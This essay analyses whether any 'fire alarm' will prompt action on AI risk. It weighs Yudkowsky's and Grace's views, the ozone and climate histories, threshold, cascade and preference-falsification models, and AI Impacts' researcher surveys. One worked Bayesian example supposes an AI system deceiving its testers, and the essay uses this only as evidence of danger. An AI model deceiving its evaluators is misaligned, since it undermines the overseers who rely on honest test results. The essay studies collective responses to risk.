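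Other commenters suggested the repair of the year 2000 computer bug and the slow spread of nuclear weapons as such successes. But Kaj Sotala recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. AI companies and their customers want AI very much, so successful bans on chemical weapons or human cloning are poor guides to whether AI could be banned.

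Hubinger and Rohin Shah made a better objection, that Soares had the wrong audience in mind. They hoped a warning shot would change the behaviour of AI companies, where some people already took the risk seriously. A company can move staff to safety work or delay a product without waiting for a new law.

Two commenters estimated the chance that a warning shot would happen and lead to a good outcome. Thomas Larsen thought a warning shot had less than a 10% chance of happening. If one did, he saw about an 80% chance that the field would become more careful and put more resources into safety, and then a 70% chance that this would be enough. Multiplying these gives less than 6%. Eli Lifland thought a warning shot was 75% likely, but he gave only a 50% chance that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that the plan would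 turn a disaster into a good outcome. His overall estimate was 0.66%.

If the Hugging Face attack counts as a warning shot, Lifland was closer to right about whether one would happen. More importantly, Larsen expected a warning shot itself to change researchers' minds, while Lifland thought its value depended on what others had prepared beforehand.

### From a disputed sign to an unmoved group

Yudkowsky's arguments strongly support the claim that somebody will be able to dispute any sign short of AGI itself, but they give much weaker support to the claim that no sign will change what most people do. A sign can persuade enough researchers, voters or officials to make a difference even if thousands of other people remain unconvinced.

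Nuclear weapons are a useful example because Yudkowsky himself relies on their history. The blog post *Warning shots* (2026) points out that governments took them seriously before anyone had detonated one. The evidence was arguable, since Fermi had doubted that a chain reaction was possible. But those governments reacted by trying to build the bomb. The example therefore shows that disputed evidence can lead governments to act, but not that they will act cautiously.

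Yudkowsky also expected little from future warning signs because of what he called the law of continued failure. He argued that an institution that has ignored an obvious danger is making many mistakes at once, and the next shock is unlikely to correct them all. He had seen this on a small scale at MIRI, where people who planned to donate "next year" were often still planning to donate "next year" a year later. This is a fair warning about people who have already made excuses, but it applies less to people who have never thought about AI risk, because they haven't put anything off.

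The effect of a series of disputed signs depends on whether people become harder to convince. Suppose each new sign convinces 10% of those who still doubt the danger. Although 90% of the remaining doubters dismiss each sign, 65% of the original doubters have changed their minds after ten. Now suppose the Lemoine effect halves the rate each time, so that the second sign convinces 5% of the remaining doubters and the third 2.5%. After ten signs, only about 19% have changed their minds, and further signs will add almost nothing. The first sign convinces 10% in both cases, so the response to it doesn't show whether later signs will lose their effect.

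MIRI's conduct suggests that its leaders don't expect the second case, or at least think they can prevent it. MIRI (2024) aims to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI, which would be pointless if nothing short of AGI could persuade them. MIRI's *The Problem* also lists signs that officials have begun to listen, including a US Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" and a report for the State Department that warned of an extinction-level threat. These signs are only talk, but in 2017 Yudkowsky expected people in authority to keep treating such talk as foolish.

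The rate could even rise. Elmore says ChatGPT affected her so strongly because she had spent years thinking about language, computers and what a talking machine would imply. She compares these ideas to a row of dominoes that ChatGPT pushed over. For someone without them, she writes, the same event would be a single domino falling. Elmore is one person, and few people change careers because of a chatbot. But if others resemble her even slightly, an alarm that fails today could leave them with ideas that make the next one more convincing.

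## The argument that ordinary evidence does part of an alarm's work

Grace agrees with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She tentatively accepts what she calls the fear shame hypothesis, that people in groups underreact to danger because they don't want to look scared. But she thinks people held back by embarrassment still become worried without an alarm, only later than they should.

She imagines a society where most people think the world is flat and nobody enjoys contradicting them. It would be nice if some event made the truth so obvious that nobody was embarrassed to state it, but such events don't happen. New evidence, discussion and a few people willing to look odd could still change most people's minds.

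The disagreement affects what undecided people should do now. Yudkowsky argues that they will feel about as uncertain as they do today until it is too late, so they should act already. Grace thinks this is a bad reason to act, just as the lack of a fire alarm for the world being round is a bad reason to believe that it is round. She wants people to judge the evidence as it comes in, and to allow for the likelihood that being around others has made them too relaxed.

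### What a ringing alarm does

If alarms work by creating common knowledge, there must be something that everyone comes to know. It can't be that there is a fire, because most alarms are false. Everyone may know that the bell is ringing, but each person still has to decide how much to worry, and the others can judge her for that. Perhaps everyone learns that there is a small risk of fire, say 1%. In theory, this could move people more than a larger risk that each person sees privately, since someone who sees a 5% risk may stay put if her friends might think she was running from a 0.01% one. But hardly anyone knows how often alarms mean fires, so a bell can't give everyone in the room the same estimate of the risk.

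Grace finds it more plausible that an alarm signals to everyone that it is time to leave, whatever the risk. She doubts this too, because people often grumble on the way out that there is no fire, and she would feel silly standing outside her own house because of a bell. She also argues that everyone knows people sometimes ignore alarms, so nobody who hears one can be sure the others now think leaving is fine. But De Freitas, Huang and Pinker found that people sometimes believe they have common knowledge when they don't, which weakens this last argument because a mistaken belief could get a crowd out of a building just as well.

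She guesses that alarms mostly help by waking people or by reaching people in another part of the building. When she searched for stories of alarms that had saved lives, she found stories about people woken at night but none about people freed from embarrassment, though she admits that the second kind is less fun to tell. She also recalls fire statistics in which most of the people who died had been awake, which counts against her guess.

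Grace thinks authority matters a lot for people who can already smell smoke. A student who stays in her room during an alarm may end up arguing with the university police, so leaving shows only that she wants to avoid an argument. The official who wrote the rule requiring students to leave did so long before any fire, so nobody could accuse him of panicking, but he needn't be any better than the students at judging danger. Grace suggests that the AI equivalent would be a university that occasionally ordered all its researchers to drop everything and work on AI risk.

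People may also leave when an alarm rings because it is considered polite, although this doesn't explain how the norm arose. Or a person may have committed herself earlier by saying that she isn't worried about the smoke but will leave if the alarm sounds. Some people make similar commitments about AI because they suspect they will get used to gradual progress and want a trigger chosen in advance.

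Any separate reason to leave would also help. The noise of an alarm is unpleasant enough to drive out people who aren't afraid. Grace thinks a frail mother who insisted on going outside would work too, and so would free beer in the car park. During the pandemic, a host could put the drinks outdoors so that guests who disliked the crowd could go out for a drink.

### Something to point to

When Grace smells smoke at home and gets up to look for a fire, she suspects that people think she is being foolish. If an alarm rang, she could look without embarrassment. The alarm might be no more reliable than her nose, but she wouldn't be asking anyone to trust her nose. She compares this to a hypochondriac buying a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, and to a manager hiring the consulting firm McKinsey.

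This is impersonal evidence, and Grace thinks there is already plenty of it for AI. Someone who asks "have you seen GPT-3?", the language model OpenAI released in 2020, is in a stronger position than someone who says that AI seems scary. The first speaker could also mention the pictures an OpenAI program drew in 2021 when asked for an armchair in the shape of an avocado, or cite the 5% chance that the median researcher gave to an outcome as bad as extinction. A listener who scoffs would then be dismissing a picture he can look up or other people's forecasts.

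An invented example shows how ordinary evidence can get people to speak up without an agreed moment for doing so. Suppose a researcher would gain 3 points by raising AI risk at lunch but lose 10 if she looked foolish. She will speak if she puts the chance of looking foolish below 30%. She puts it at 40% when she has only her own judgement to offer, so she keeps quiet, but having a survey figure to cite lowers her estimate to 25%, and she speaks. A bolder colleague who started at 20% had already spoken. A shyer one goes from 60% to 45% and still says nothing, but a smaller drop would now be enough to get her to speak. None of them has to know whether the others have seen the figure, and a less impressive figure would lead fewer people to speak.

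This is the strongest part of the essay because it explains how evidence can be useful without settling anything. Yudkowsky was looking for a sign that would end the argument, but someone who brings up AI risk at lunch only needs enough evidence to make the remark defensible. Still, Grace supports this mostly with her own experience of looking for fires.

Her examples also provide different kinds of evidence. A listener can be amazed by an avocado chair and see no danger in it. The survey figure is about danger, but it helps persuade him only if he respects the researchers' judgement. Grace thinks the news that Stephen Hawking was worried about AI came closer to an alarm than AlphaGo did, because a famous person had taken responsibility for the judgement.

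In discussing the survey, Grace wrote that most machine learning researchers agree there is a serious risk. One reader objected in the comments that a researcher can put the chance of disaster at 5% and not consider that serious. The objection is fair. Few researchers name extinction as their main worry, so anyone who cites the survey is safer giving the number than saying that the experts are alarmed.

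### How concern escalates

In Grace's experience, people who smell smoke talk about it rather than sit in silence. One asks casually whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and says it might be smoke. A third gets up to look, and someone mentions the dry grass in the next room. Each person learns a little about how worried the others are, and those who remain worried look for more information, until the group agrees that there is a problem or drops the subject.

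Concern can also fall this way. Grace and some colleagues were once standing in a foreign city square when they heard an extremely loud bang. They remarked on it, joked about bombs and changed the subject. She thinks the jokes were partly a way of testing whether anyone else was worried, and that the worried people relaxed when others joked back. She kept investigating on her phone, without letting the others see.

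Someone who leaves the building stakes her reputation on there being a fire. Those who remain can infer that a fire is more likely and that leaving is now less embarrassing, so each departure makes the next one easier. A single ally can make a big difference, because two people who leave together can feel mildly superior to those who stay.

If it stays unclear for a long time whether there is a fire, the people in the car park and the people indoors may start to resent each other. Grace uses this to explain why many people love announcing their fears, which the fear shame hypothesis explains poorly. If the yellow party worries about an excess of frogs, a yellow supporter who sounds terrified of frogs will win praise from the people she cares about, and only the greens will laugh at her. Grace sees this pattern in arguments over climate change and Covid.

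Concern about AI risk could also become a badge of party membership, and the gap that has opened between American liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls may be an early sign of this. Concern would then be easier to voice in one party and harder to voice in the other. Grace lists politicization among her possible remedies, but she suspects it would make it harder for everyone to join in the end. That would matter a great deal if restrictions on AI needed votes from both parties.

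### What happened with ozone and other dangers

Grace also argues from history, listing several dangers that people took seriously without, as far as she knows, any alarm. The damage to the ozone layer from industrial gases called CFCs is the easiest case to check. The table combines her account with the dates in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC’s*.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 1970–71 | Critics fear that supersonic airliners such as Concorde will harm the ozone layer |
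| 1974 | Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina warn about CFCs from aerosol cans |
| 1976 | The US National Academy of Sciences reports strong evidence for their theory |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs as aerosol propellants |
| 1979 | The European Community adopts a voluntary limit on production |
| 1981 | A United Nations working group starts to draft a treaty |
| 1985 | Twenty countries sign the Vienna Convention in March; British scientists report a large loss of ozone over Antarctica |
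| 1987 | Countries agree to control CFCs in the Montreal Protocol |

The 1970s fit Grace's account well. *The evolution of policy responses to stratospheric ozone depletion* traces political concern from supersonic aircraft to spray cans, and then to the American ban on nonessential uses. That ban came seven years before what the National Academies' *The Ozone Layer and Ultraviolet Radiation* calls the first unmistakable sign of human-induced change in the global environment. These dates don't fit the conventional story, described by Pielke in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, that scientists first became certain and the public then demanded action.

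That sign was the Antarctic ozone hole, whose discovery Grace leaves out. After a quick look at Wikipedia, she named the 1976 report as the nearest thing to an alarm. The 1985 discovery is a much better candidate. Ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than 40% since the 1960s, and the news stunned atmospheric chemists. The Vienna Convention had no controls on CFCs. The Montreal Protocol introduced them two years later, and IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* credits the discovery with spurring countries on.

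Other factors also contributed to the response. Hammitt (2009) also mentions in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* that the spray-can bans had proved inadequate. According to the National Academies, renewed growth in CFC emissions was one of the main reasons interest in regulation revived. Diplomats had also been working on a treaty for four years when the news came. So concern about ozone built up gradually, and then one event probably sped up the response a good deal.

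The faster response after the ozone hole was discovered doesn't show that the discovery worked as Yudkowsky says alarms do, by removing the fear of embarrassment. *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* argues that proof that Covid came from a laboratory leak should barely change the views of someone who already thought such leaks fairly likely. The ozone hole, however, surprised even the specialists, so a government with no fear of embarrassment would still have had good reason to do more in 1987 than in 1984.

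Concern about climate change built up with no obvious turning point. Resources for the Future's *Negotiating Agreements on Global Change* describes calls for action at a conference in Toronto in 1988 and by heads of state in The Hague and Paris in 1989. The growing attention led the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to study possible international responses. But *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000) found that climate change was still in a "public limbo". It argues that the ozone threat felt immediate and came with simple metaphors from popular culture, while climate change did neither.

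Climate change therefore supports Grace's claim that people can become concerned without an alarm, but what followed that concern is discouraging. The comparison with ozone isn't a clean test of whether alarms help, since replacing the gas in a spray can is far easier than replacing coal and oil.

A commenter on Grace's essay thought AI had a similar problem with metaphors. Nobody has encountered a machine far more intelligent than people, so an alarm about one can't remind people of past experience the way a fire alarm reminds nearly everyone of fires they have seen. He suggested comparing AI to climate change instead of to the *Terminator* films. This may not help much if climate change was itself hard to picture.

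Grace discusses her other two main cases more briefly. One is concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. As she understands it, this concern began with a few scientists who disliked certain experiments and grew until the Asilomar conference of 1975, though other scientists remained opposed to the end. If so, this is a good example of escalation, but the field was small enough for many of its leading researchers to meet in one place.

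The bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 looks more like an alarm, since the whole world could take the danger seriously at the same moment. Grace isn't sure what the equivalent of leaving the building would have been. If it was surrender, Japan still hadn't done so three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki. But surrender is a poor measure of whether people recognized the danger, as she partly admits. A government can understand what a weapon does and still be divided over how to respond.

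### Grace's doubts about her own view

Grace isn't certain that groups underreact. Three people who each doubt that some smoke is dangerous have more evidence between them than one person does, so they may reasonably stay when someone alone would go to check. The smoke in the experiments was harmless, so the groups that stayed were technically right. People may worry too much when alone, and being in a group may correct this. In an informal Twitter poll, a decent minority said they felt pressure to be cautious more often than pressure not to be.

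She also doubts that people are embarrassed by fear itself. She would find it hard to wear a cape in public, to correct a professor's equation, or to leave a room full of people filling in forms, even if hundred-dollar bills were falling outside the window, though none of these would make her look scared. She uses a friend's word, "groupstruck", for people who are held back like this by other people's attention.

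One possible explanation is that someone who walks out seems to be asking the others to follow, and they may publicly refuse. Grace imagines announcing that she is leaving because she is unreasonably cautious. This should make leaving harder if what held her back was shame about being afraid, but easier if it was seeming to give orders. Her intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

This may limit her argument about citable evidence. Citing a survey figure protects a researcher from seeming timid, but it may not help much if she fears that mentioning extinction will sound like telling colleagues to change jobs.

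### Her remedies

The essay ends with 16 suggestions that Grace thinks might work. Several would make it easier to speak up. Worried people can voice their concern regularly so that others don't have to go first, and everyone can respond to odd-sounding fears with curiosity instead of laughter. Researchers can produce more evidence that people can cite. Organizers can split an audience of 500 into a hundred groups of five, since some groups would probably act and the rest might see them. They can also have people discuss a question in pairs before anyone has to disagree in front of the room.

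Other suggestions would make action depend less on courage. In one of the films Grace describes, people who had sat through an alarm left quickly when a fire warden told them to. She imagines an AI company giving someone similar authority to halt projects. People with no reason to be embarrassed could write the rules well in advance. Individuals could write down now what would make them change course, so they notice if their standards slip.

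She also suggests building an alarm. Researchers would choose measurable AI benchmarks early, get respected institutions to agree on what each result should trigger, and publish how close AI systems were to those results. In her half-joking version, sirens blare from every building when GPT-7 arrives, until the authorities have checked that it is safe. She says the measure of risk "needn't be accurate at all" if people have agreed beforehand to heed it.

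This brings her closer to Yudkowsky than the rest of the essay suggests. A siren with an agreed response would create the common knowledge that he thinks real alarms create. But he was asking whether an AI advance would create that knowledge by itself, while she points out that people had to invent fire alarms too.

### Where the reply falls short

The most forceful comment on the essay accepted that alarms are rare and said this was the problem. The commenter asked how, on Grace's view, the world had handled Covid so badly, or how the *Challenger* and Chernobyl disasters had happened. These cases don't refute her, because she never claimed that the usual process works well, and wrote that it "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". But she picked her examples from memory, and dangers that people took seriously are easier to remember than warnings they ignored.

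The *Challenger* disaster also shows that a citable reason can fail to change a decision. Engineers argued against the launch the night before, citing data on earlier damage to the rocket seals, but managers went ahead. The data gave the engineers grounds to object but no power to stop the launch. Similarly, an employee of an AI company can quote the 5% to her manager, but that doesn't make it any safer for the company to slow down while its rivals don't. Action by one small group is easier, and another forum user pointed out that an event can be a fire alarm for one group and mean little to wider society.

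Escalation may also be too slow. Grace says in a footnote that she is more worried about AI than most people are, and suspects that by the time everyone is ready to act, it will be too late. The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after Rowland and Molina's warning about ozone, with one dramatic discovery in between. At the same pace, counting from Grace's essay, a treaty on AI would come in 2034, which is early enough if AGI is twenty years away but not if it is five.

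Finally, a figure can be easy to cite and still be wrong. Citing a survey protects a speaker because the number isn't her own, and a bad number protects her just as well. The protection weakens once listeners know the objections to the survey, so people who cite a poor figure that has become famous could look more foolish than if they had relied on their own judgement. Reassuring figures offer the same protection. In 2016, a researcher who preferred not to think about AI risk could cite the median forecast that machines would not outdo people at every task until 2061.

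## When small signals add up and when they tip a group

Yudkowsky was looking for a single signal that would make people act, while Grace described many signals that each help a little. Simple mathematics shows that both patterns can occur in the same people, because a person's belief can change gradually while their behavior changes all at once.

### One person's belief

A researcher might put the chance that AI is heading for disaster at 2% and then watch an AI system deceive its testers. She thinks a system would do this 30% of the time if AI were heading for disaster and 10% of the time if it weren't, so the deception is three times as likely if the danger is real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, therefore multiplies her odds by three. They rise from 2:98 to 6:98, a probability of about 6%.

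If the system had behaved honestly, her estimate should have fallen only to about 1.6%, because she expected honesty most of the time anyway.

Suppose she now has a reason to hesitate, because she would lose 1 point by moving to a job in AI safety. She values the good she would do there at 10 points if AI is heading for disaster and at nothing if it isn't, so the move is worth it once her estimate of the chance of disaster passes 10%. The table shows what happens as she sees more pieces of evidence, each three times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't.

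| Pieces of evidence | Her estimate | Does she move? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2% | No |
| 1 | 6% | No |
| 2 | 16% | Yes |
| 3 | 36% | Yes |
| 4 | 62% | Yes |

She would probably say that the second piece of evidence prompted her to act. But the first was just as strong, and without it the second would have brought her to only 6%. Someone who saw only her actions would conclude that the first had no effect.

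The calculation treats the pieces of evidence as independent, but in practice they often aren't. Two demonstrations of the same flaw in the same system provide little more evidence than one. A survey of researchers who have all seen those demonstrations also adds less than it seems to.

### Predictable updating

In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described people who become much more worried whenever an impressive new AI system comes out. This makes sense if the system surprised them, but if they had expected it, he argued, they should have been more worried beforehand.

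A person's belief today should equal the average of the beliefs she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone might think AI has a 50% chance of passing a striking test next year, and that she would put the chance of disaster at 30% if it passes and 6% if it doesn't. She should then put the chance of disaster at 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 6% = 18% now. If she says 6% because nothing has happened yet, she is treating a pass as impossible.

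A person may be able to predict which way her belief will probably move, even if her expected change is zero. Carlsmith imagines someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then hypothetical, will be "scary smart". She would put the chance of disaster at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her estimate now should be 42%. When she finds out, she has an 80% chance of going up by 8 points and a 20% chance of going down by 32, which average out to zero.

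The same rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. For example, no one should see more than a one-in-ten chance that their probability will grow tenfold. Someone who says 1% but sees a 20% chance of ending up at 10% ought to be at 2% or more already. The rule also applies to people who say they will worry when the experts do. If a survey of researchers that showed widespread alarm would take someone to 20%, and she sees a one-in-four chance of such a survey within five years, she should be at 5% or more today.

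Carlsmith broke the rule himself in a 2021 report, where he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply about an 8% chance of catastrophe if such systems arrive. But when he imagined facing machines that could outdo people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be far more frightened than an 8% chance would justify. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

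Carlsmith's explanation is that feelings respond to what people can see up close. A soldier may know before he leaves home that friends will die, and still be unprepared when they do. Carlsmith had expected language models to improve quickly, but using a new one still felt to him like a "fire alarm". A friend had also told him that AI characters would soon inhabit simulated worlds, and he had not doubted it. Months later, he read about researchers who had put 25 such characters into a world like that of the game *The Sims*, and he felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation.

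A demonstration can therefore frighten people who learn nothing new from it. Their fear may be useful if it gets them to act on what they already believed, but it can still overstate the risk. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on the plane, and she shouldn't raise her estimate in advance. Feelings can also be too weak. Carlsmith suggests that when an AI feat happens, people may find it less scary than they had imagined because they are still sitting in the same flat with the same back pain.

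Carlsmith's evidence is mostly introspection, and he warns against applying the rule too rigidly. Someone whose old estimate was careless should correct it, even if the correction is larger than the rule allows. His worry also varies from day to day. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once. If so, a researcher's answer to a survey depends partly on which arguments she remembers when she takes it.

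### When waiting is reasonable

Grace also gave Carlsmith an example of someone who should expect to become more worried. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. He thinks one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill him, so his chance of dying is 8%. He will probably see no sign, and his estimate should then rise to 10%. If it jumps to 50% instead, he didn't really believe his earlier numbers.

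Many people could expect AGI within decades, think it will probably turn out fine, and become a little more worried each year that progress doesn't stall. This isn't irrational, as long as the increases in worry stay small.

Whether to act now is a separate question, because waiting can spare someone an unnecessary precaution. Suppose a person puts the risk of disaster at 18% and expects a demonstration next year to move her estimate to 30% or 6%, with equal probability. She would lose 100 points in a disaster, or 15 points by taking a precaution that prevents it. Her expected loss is 18 if she never takes the precaution and 15 if she takes it now. If she waits and takes it only if her estimate rises to 30%, her expected loss is 0.5 × 15 + 0.5 × 6 = 10.5, so she should wait.

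This assumes that the precaution would work just as well a year later. If the delay might make it fail, waiting is better only if the precaution would still work at least 70% of the time. People who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about waiting because one thinks the sign will come in time to be useful and the other doesn't. Yudkowsky's case for acting early depends heavily on timing, since he expects the clearest signs to come last.

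### Groups with thresholds

Many people also look at what others are doing before they act. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must act before she does. His main example is a riot, where each rioter is less likely to be arrested as more people join.

A hundred people are standing in a square. Each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Now two people are rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all 100 do. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, nobody would join the first rioter.

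The two crowds are almost identical, but Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker. In general, if F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r is the share acting now, then the share acting at the next step will be F(r). The process stops when F(r) = r.

The average threshold is a poor predictor of how many people will riot. Granovetter modeled crowds of 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. At most about six people rioted when the spread of thresholds (the standard deviation) was below about 12.2, but nearly everyone did when it was just above that.

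The same model can describe employees deciding whether to sign an open letter about AI risk. If they resemble the crowd that stopped at one, all 100 would sign after a demonstration that made each of them slightly bolder, so that everyone needed one fewer colleague to go first. In a company with a wider gap in its thresholds, the same demonstration might add one signature or none, so a weak response would tell us little about how worried the staff were.

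Full chain reactions may be rarer than this example suggests, because they need someone at every step. Granovetter calculated what happens when crowds of 100 form at random in a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds. In just over half of them, at most one person riots, because the crowd lacks either someone with a threshold of 0 or someone with a threshold of 1. He also simulated crowds in which people paid more attention to friends than to strangers. The crowd in which everyone would otherwise have rioted usually ended up with one rioter, while the crowd that would otherwise have stopped at one rarely got beyond five or ten.

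A sudden change in behaviour also doesn't prove that people are copying each other. Granovetter borrows an example from the sociologist Max Weber, who noted that people who open their umbrellas at the start of a shower are mostly reacting to the rain. If hundreds of researchers speak out the day after an alarming demonstration, they may each be responding to the demonstration rather than to each other.

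### Hidden views

People can respond to their colleagues' concern only if they know about it. The economist Timur Kuran (1989) built a theory of revolutions on this problem in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He uses the term preference falsification for when people publicly support something they privately oppose. In his model, people weigh the rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of misrepresenting their own views. The rewards of joining the opposition grow with its apparent size, so a widely hated government can look secure until shortly before it falls.

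Iran is his most striking case. The Shah fled in January 1979. A CIA study had found the country stable in September 1977, and in December 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini's lieutenants were still looking for somewhere for him to live when his French visa expired.

Kuran separates what people want from what they expect others to support. In one of his examples, nobody openly backs the opposition as long as people expect its support to be below 20%, but if something persuades them that it is above 20%, everyone ends up joining. In another example, where fewer people want change and speaking out brings smaller rewards, no shift in expectations is enough to make that happen. He also shows that 20% of people can have the strongest possible desire for change and still all keep quiet. He concludes that greater private discontent can prepare a revolution but can't start one by itself.

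That conclusion depends on his assumption that nobody will go first. In Granovetter's stuck crowd, someone already has, so the rest follow if one more person wants change badly enough to lower her threshold from 2 to 1. The lesson for AI risk therefore depends partly on whether a few people are already speaking out. Some are, including Hubinger and Coxon, though an employee may care more about whether anyone on her own team is speaking out.

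Kuran thought that ordinary citizens were unlikely to uncover hidden discontent by polling each other, because a poll takes time and money and most of the benefit goes to other people. AI Impacts has done the polling for AI researchers. If many of them hide their worry, its surveys could have the same effect as Kuran's revolutionary leaders, who convince people that the opposition is larger than it looks. Kuran wrote about political preferences, but Cass Sunstein (2025), in *Preference Falsification*, applies the idea to beliefs as well. Neither Kuran nor Sunstein shows that AI researchers are hiding their worry, and if they aren't, the surveys can't have this effect.

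### Silence that misleads

Silence can also mislead people who have nothing to hide and don't care about fitting in. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed how this happens. In an informational cascade, people can see what others did but not why, and eventually it becomes sensible for each person to ignore her own evidence and copy them.

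Ann, Bob and Carol work at an AI company and decide in turn whether to report a new system as dangerous. Each starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it is. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time, and each will report the system if they think it is more likely dangerous than not.

Ann's test is reassuring, so she says nothing. Bob's is alarming, but he can infer Ann's result from her silence. The two results cancel out, so he tosses a coin and happens to stay silent. Carol's test is alarming too. She sees two silent colleagues and doesn't know about the coin, so she puts the chance of danger at only 43% and stays silent. If she had seen all three results, she would have put it at 70%. She would have stayed silent whatever her test had shown, so her silence adds no information, and everyone after her is in the same position.

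With tests this accurate, a long line of employees will settle on the wrong choice about a quarter of the time. If a hundred of them pooled their results, they would almost never be wrong. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) draw the same contrast in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of later research. They cite the real example of patients who turned down good donor kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue had done so.

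Cascades are easy to break because they rest on little evidence. Suppose someone publishes a finding that is 1.5 times more likely if the system is dangerous than if it is safe. An employee with an alarming test result then goes from 43% to 53% confident that the system is dangerous, and reports it. An employee with a reassuring result would still stay silent, so people's actions reveal their evidence again. A weak public signal can therefore have a large effect even when nobody fears embarrassment.

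The model fits a line of safety testers better than a whole profession. In the model, Carol knows that Ann and Bob looked into the danger before they kept quiet. A real researcher who never mentions AI risk may not have thought about it, so her colleagues learn less from her silence. They would learn more by asking her, which nobody in the model can do.

### Speaking up when others might

In the last model, what people expect of each other matters even though nobody learns anything about the danger. An employee is deciding whether to object to her company's plans at a meeting. If she objects, she gains 3 points if enough colleagues back her and loses 2 if they don't. If q is the chance that they will, she should object when 3q − 2(1 − q) is above zero, which is when q is above 40%.

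Say she puts q at 35%. At a meeting, her manager then reads out a survey in which researchers gave a 10% chance of disaster. She already thought 10% was about right, so her view of the danger stays the same. But she now knows that everyone there has heard the figure, so she raises q to 45% and speaks. If she had read the survey alone, q might have stayed at 35%. The loudspeaker in the common-knowledge experiments worked in a similar way.

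In the model, a group can also stay silent for a long time because each person is right to keep quiet while everyone expects silence, even though each would be right to speak if everyone expected support. A survey can make people more or less willing to speak. If someone who was about to speak learns from it that her colleagues are less worried than she had assumed, q falls and she may keep quiet.

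People also differ in how much they can lose. A senior scientist who would lose 1 point should speak when q is above 25%, while a junior employee who would lose 6 should wait until it is above 67%. If the senior scientist speaks first, the junior employee may raise her estimate of q and speak too, as in Granovetter's chain of thresholds.

### Telling the models apart

The table compares what each model predicts.

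| Model | After a striking demonstration | After a survey of researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian updating with a cost of acting | Estimates change if the demonstration was a surprise; only people near their limit act | Estimates change among people who trust researchers and expected a different figure |
| Thresholds | One person may act and set off many others, or nobody may follow | Little changes unless the survey gets someone to act openly |
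| Preference falsification | Worry grows in private, but people stay quiet if they think they are alone | Many speak out if the survey reveals enough hidden worry |
| Cascade | Shared evidence lets people trust their own judgement again | The same happens if the survey reveals judgements that silence had concealed |
| Coordination | People speak if they expect the demonstration to make colleagues speak | People speak if the survey is public and makes support seem likely |

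Most opinion polls can't separate these explanations because they measure only what respondents think about AI. Researchers would need to interview the same people before and after a signal, and ask them how great they think the danger is, what they think their colleagues' average estimate is, and whether they have talked about the danger at work. If people's own estimates rise and those who were nearly ready to act do so, regardless of what they think their colleagues believe, Bayesian updating is enough to explain the change. If people start to speak while their own estimates stay the same, the change probably came from what they expect of others.

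In an experiment, researchers could tell members of some teams privately what their colleagues believe, and tell other teams the same thing at a meeting. If the coordination model is right, more people should speak up after the meeting. A larger gap between named and anonymous answers on one team than on others would suggest that its members are hiding their views. To test for a cascade, researchers could show some employees only which colleagues had stayed silent, and show others the evidence those colleagues had seen.

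Thresholds are harder to measure, since people may not know their own. Granovetter suggests inferring them from the order in which people act, and describes David Dozier's attempt to do this with records of when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to estimate how thresholds depended on women's characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The threshold model did far better than standard methods when those characteristics explained more than half the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. But some of the characteristics could only have been measured after adoption had begun, so this wasn't a true forecast. A similar study of AI companies could use the order in which employees sign open letters. It would need many companies, because two with almost identical staff could respond very differently.

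The interviews would also have to begin before the event. Kuran notes that after a revolution, people have good reason to exaggerate how early they turned against the old government. If worrying about AI becomes respectable, researchers may likewise remember that they were worried all along, and only their earlier answers could show otherwise.

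## Surveys of AI researchers as a signal

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016, so its records show what they thought at the time, both before and after ChatGPT. In 2016 and 2022 it invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences. From 2023 it also invited people who had published at three more conferences or in a journal. The table draws on Grace and colleagues, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and Portfolio.

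| Wave | Respondents | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing every task | Even chance of machines doing every occupation | Median chance of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 | about 2137 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey, then revised this to 2060 after cleaning the data. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance within ten years. Grace and colleagues fit a curve to each person's answers, average the curves, and report the year in which the average reaches 50%, so none of the dates is a typical researcher's answer.

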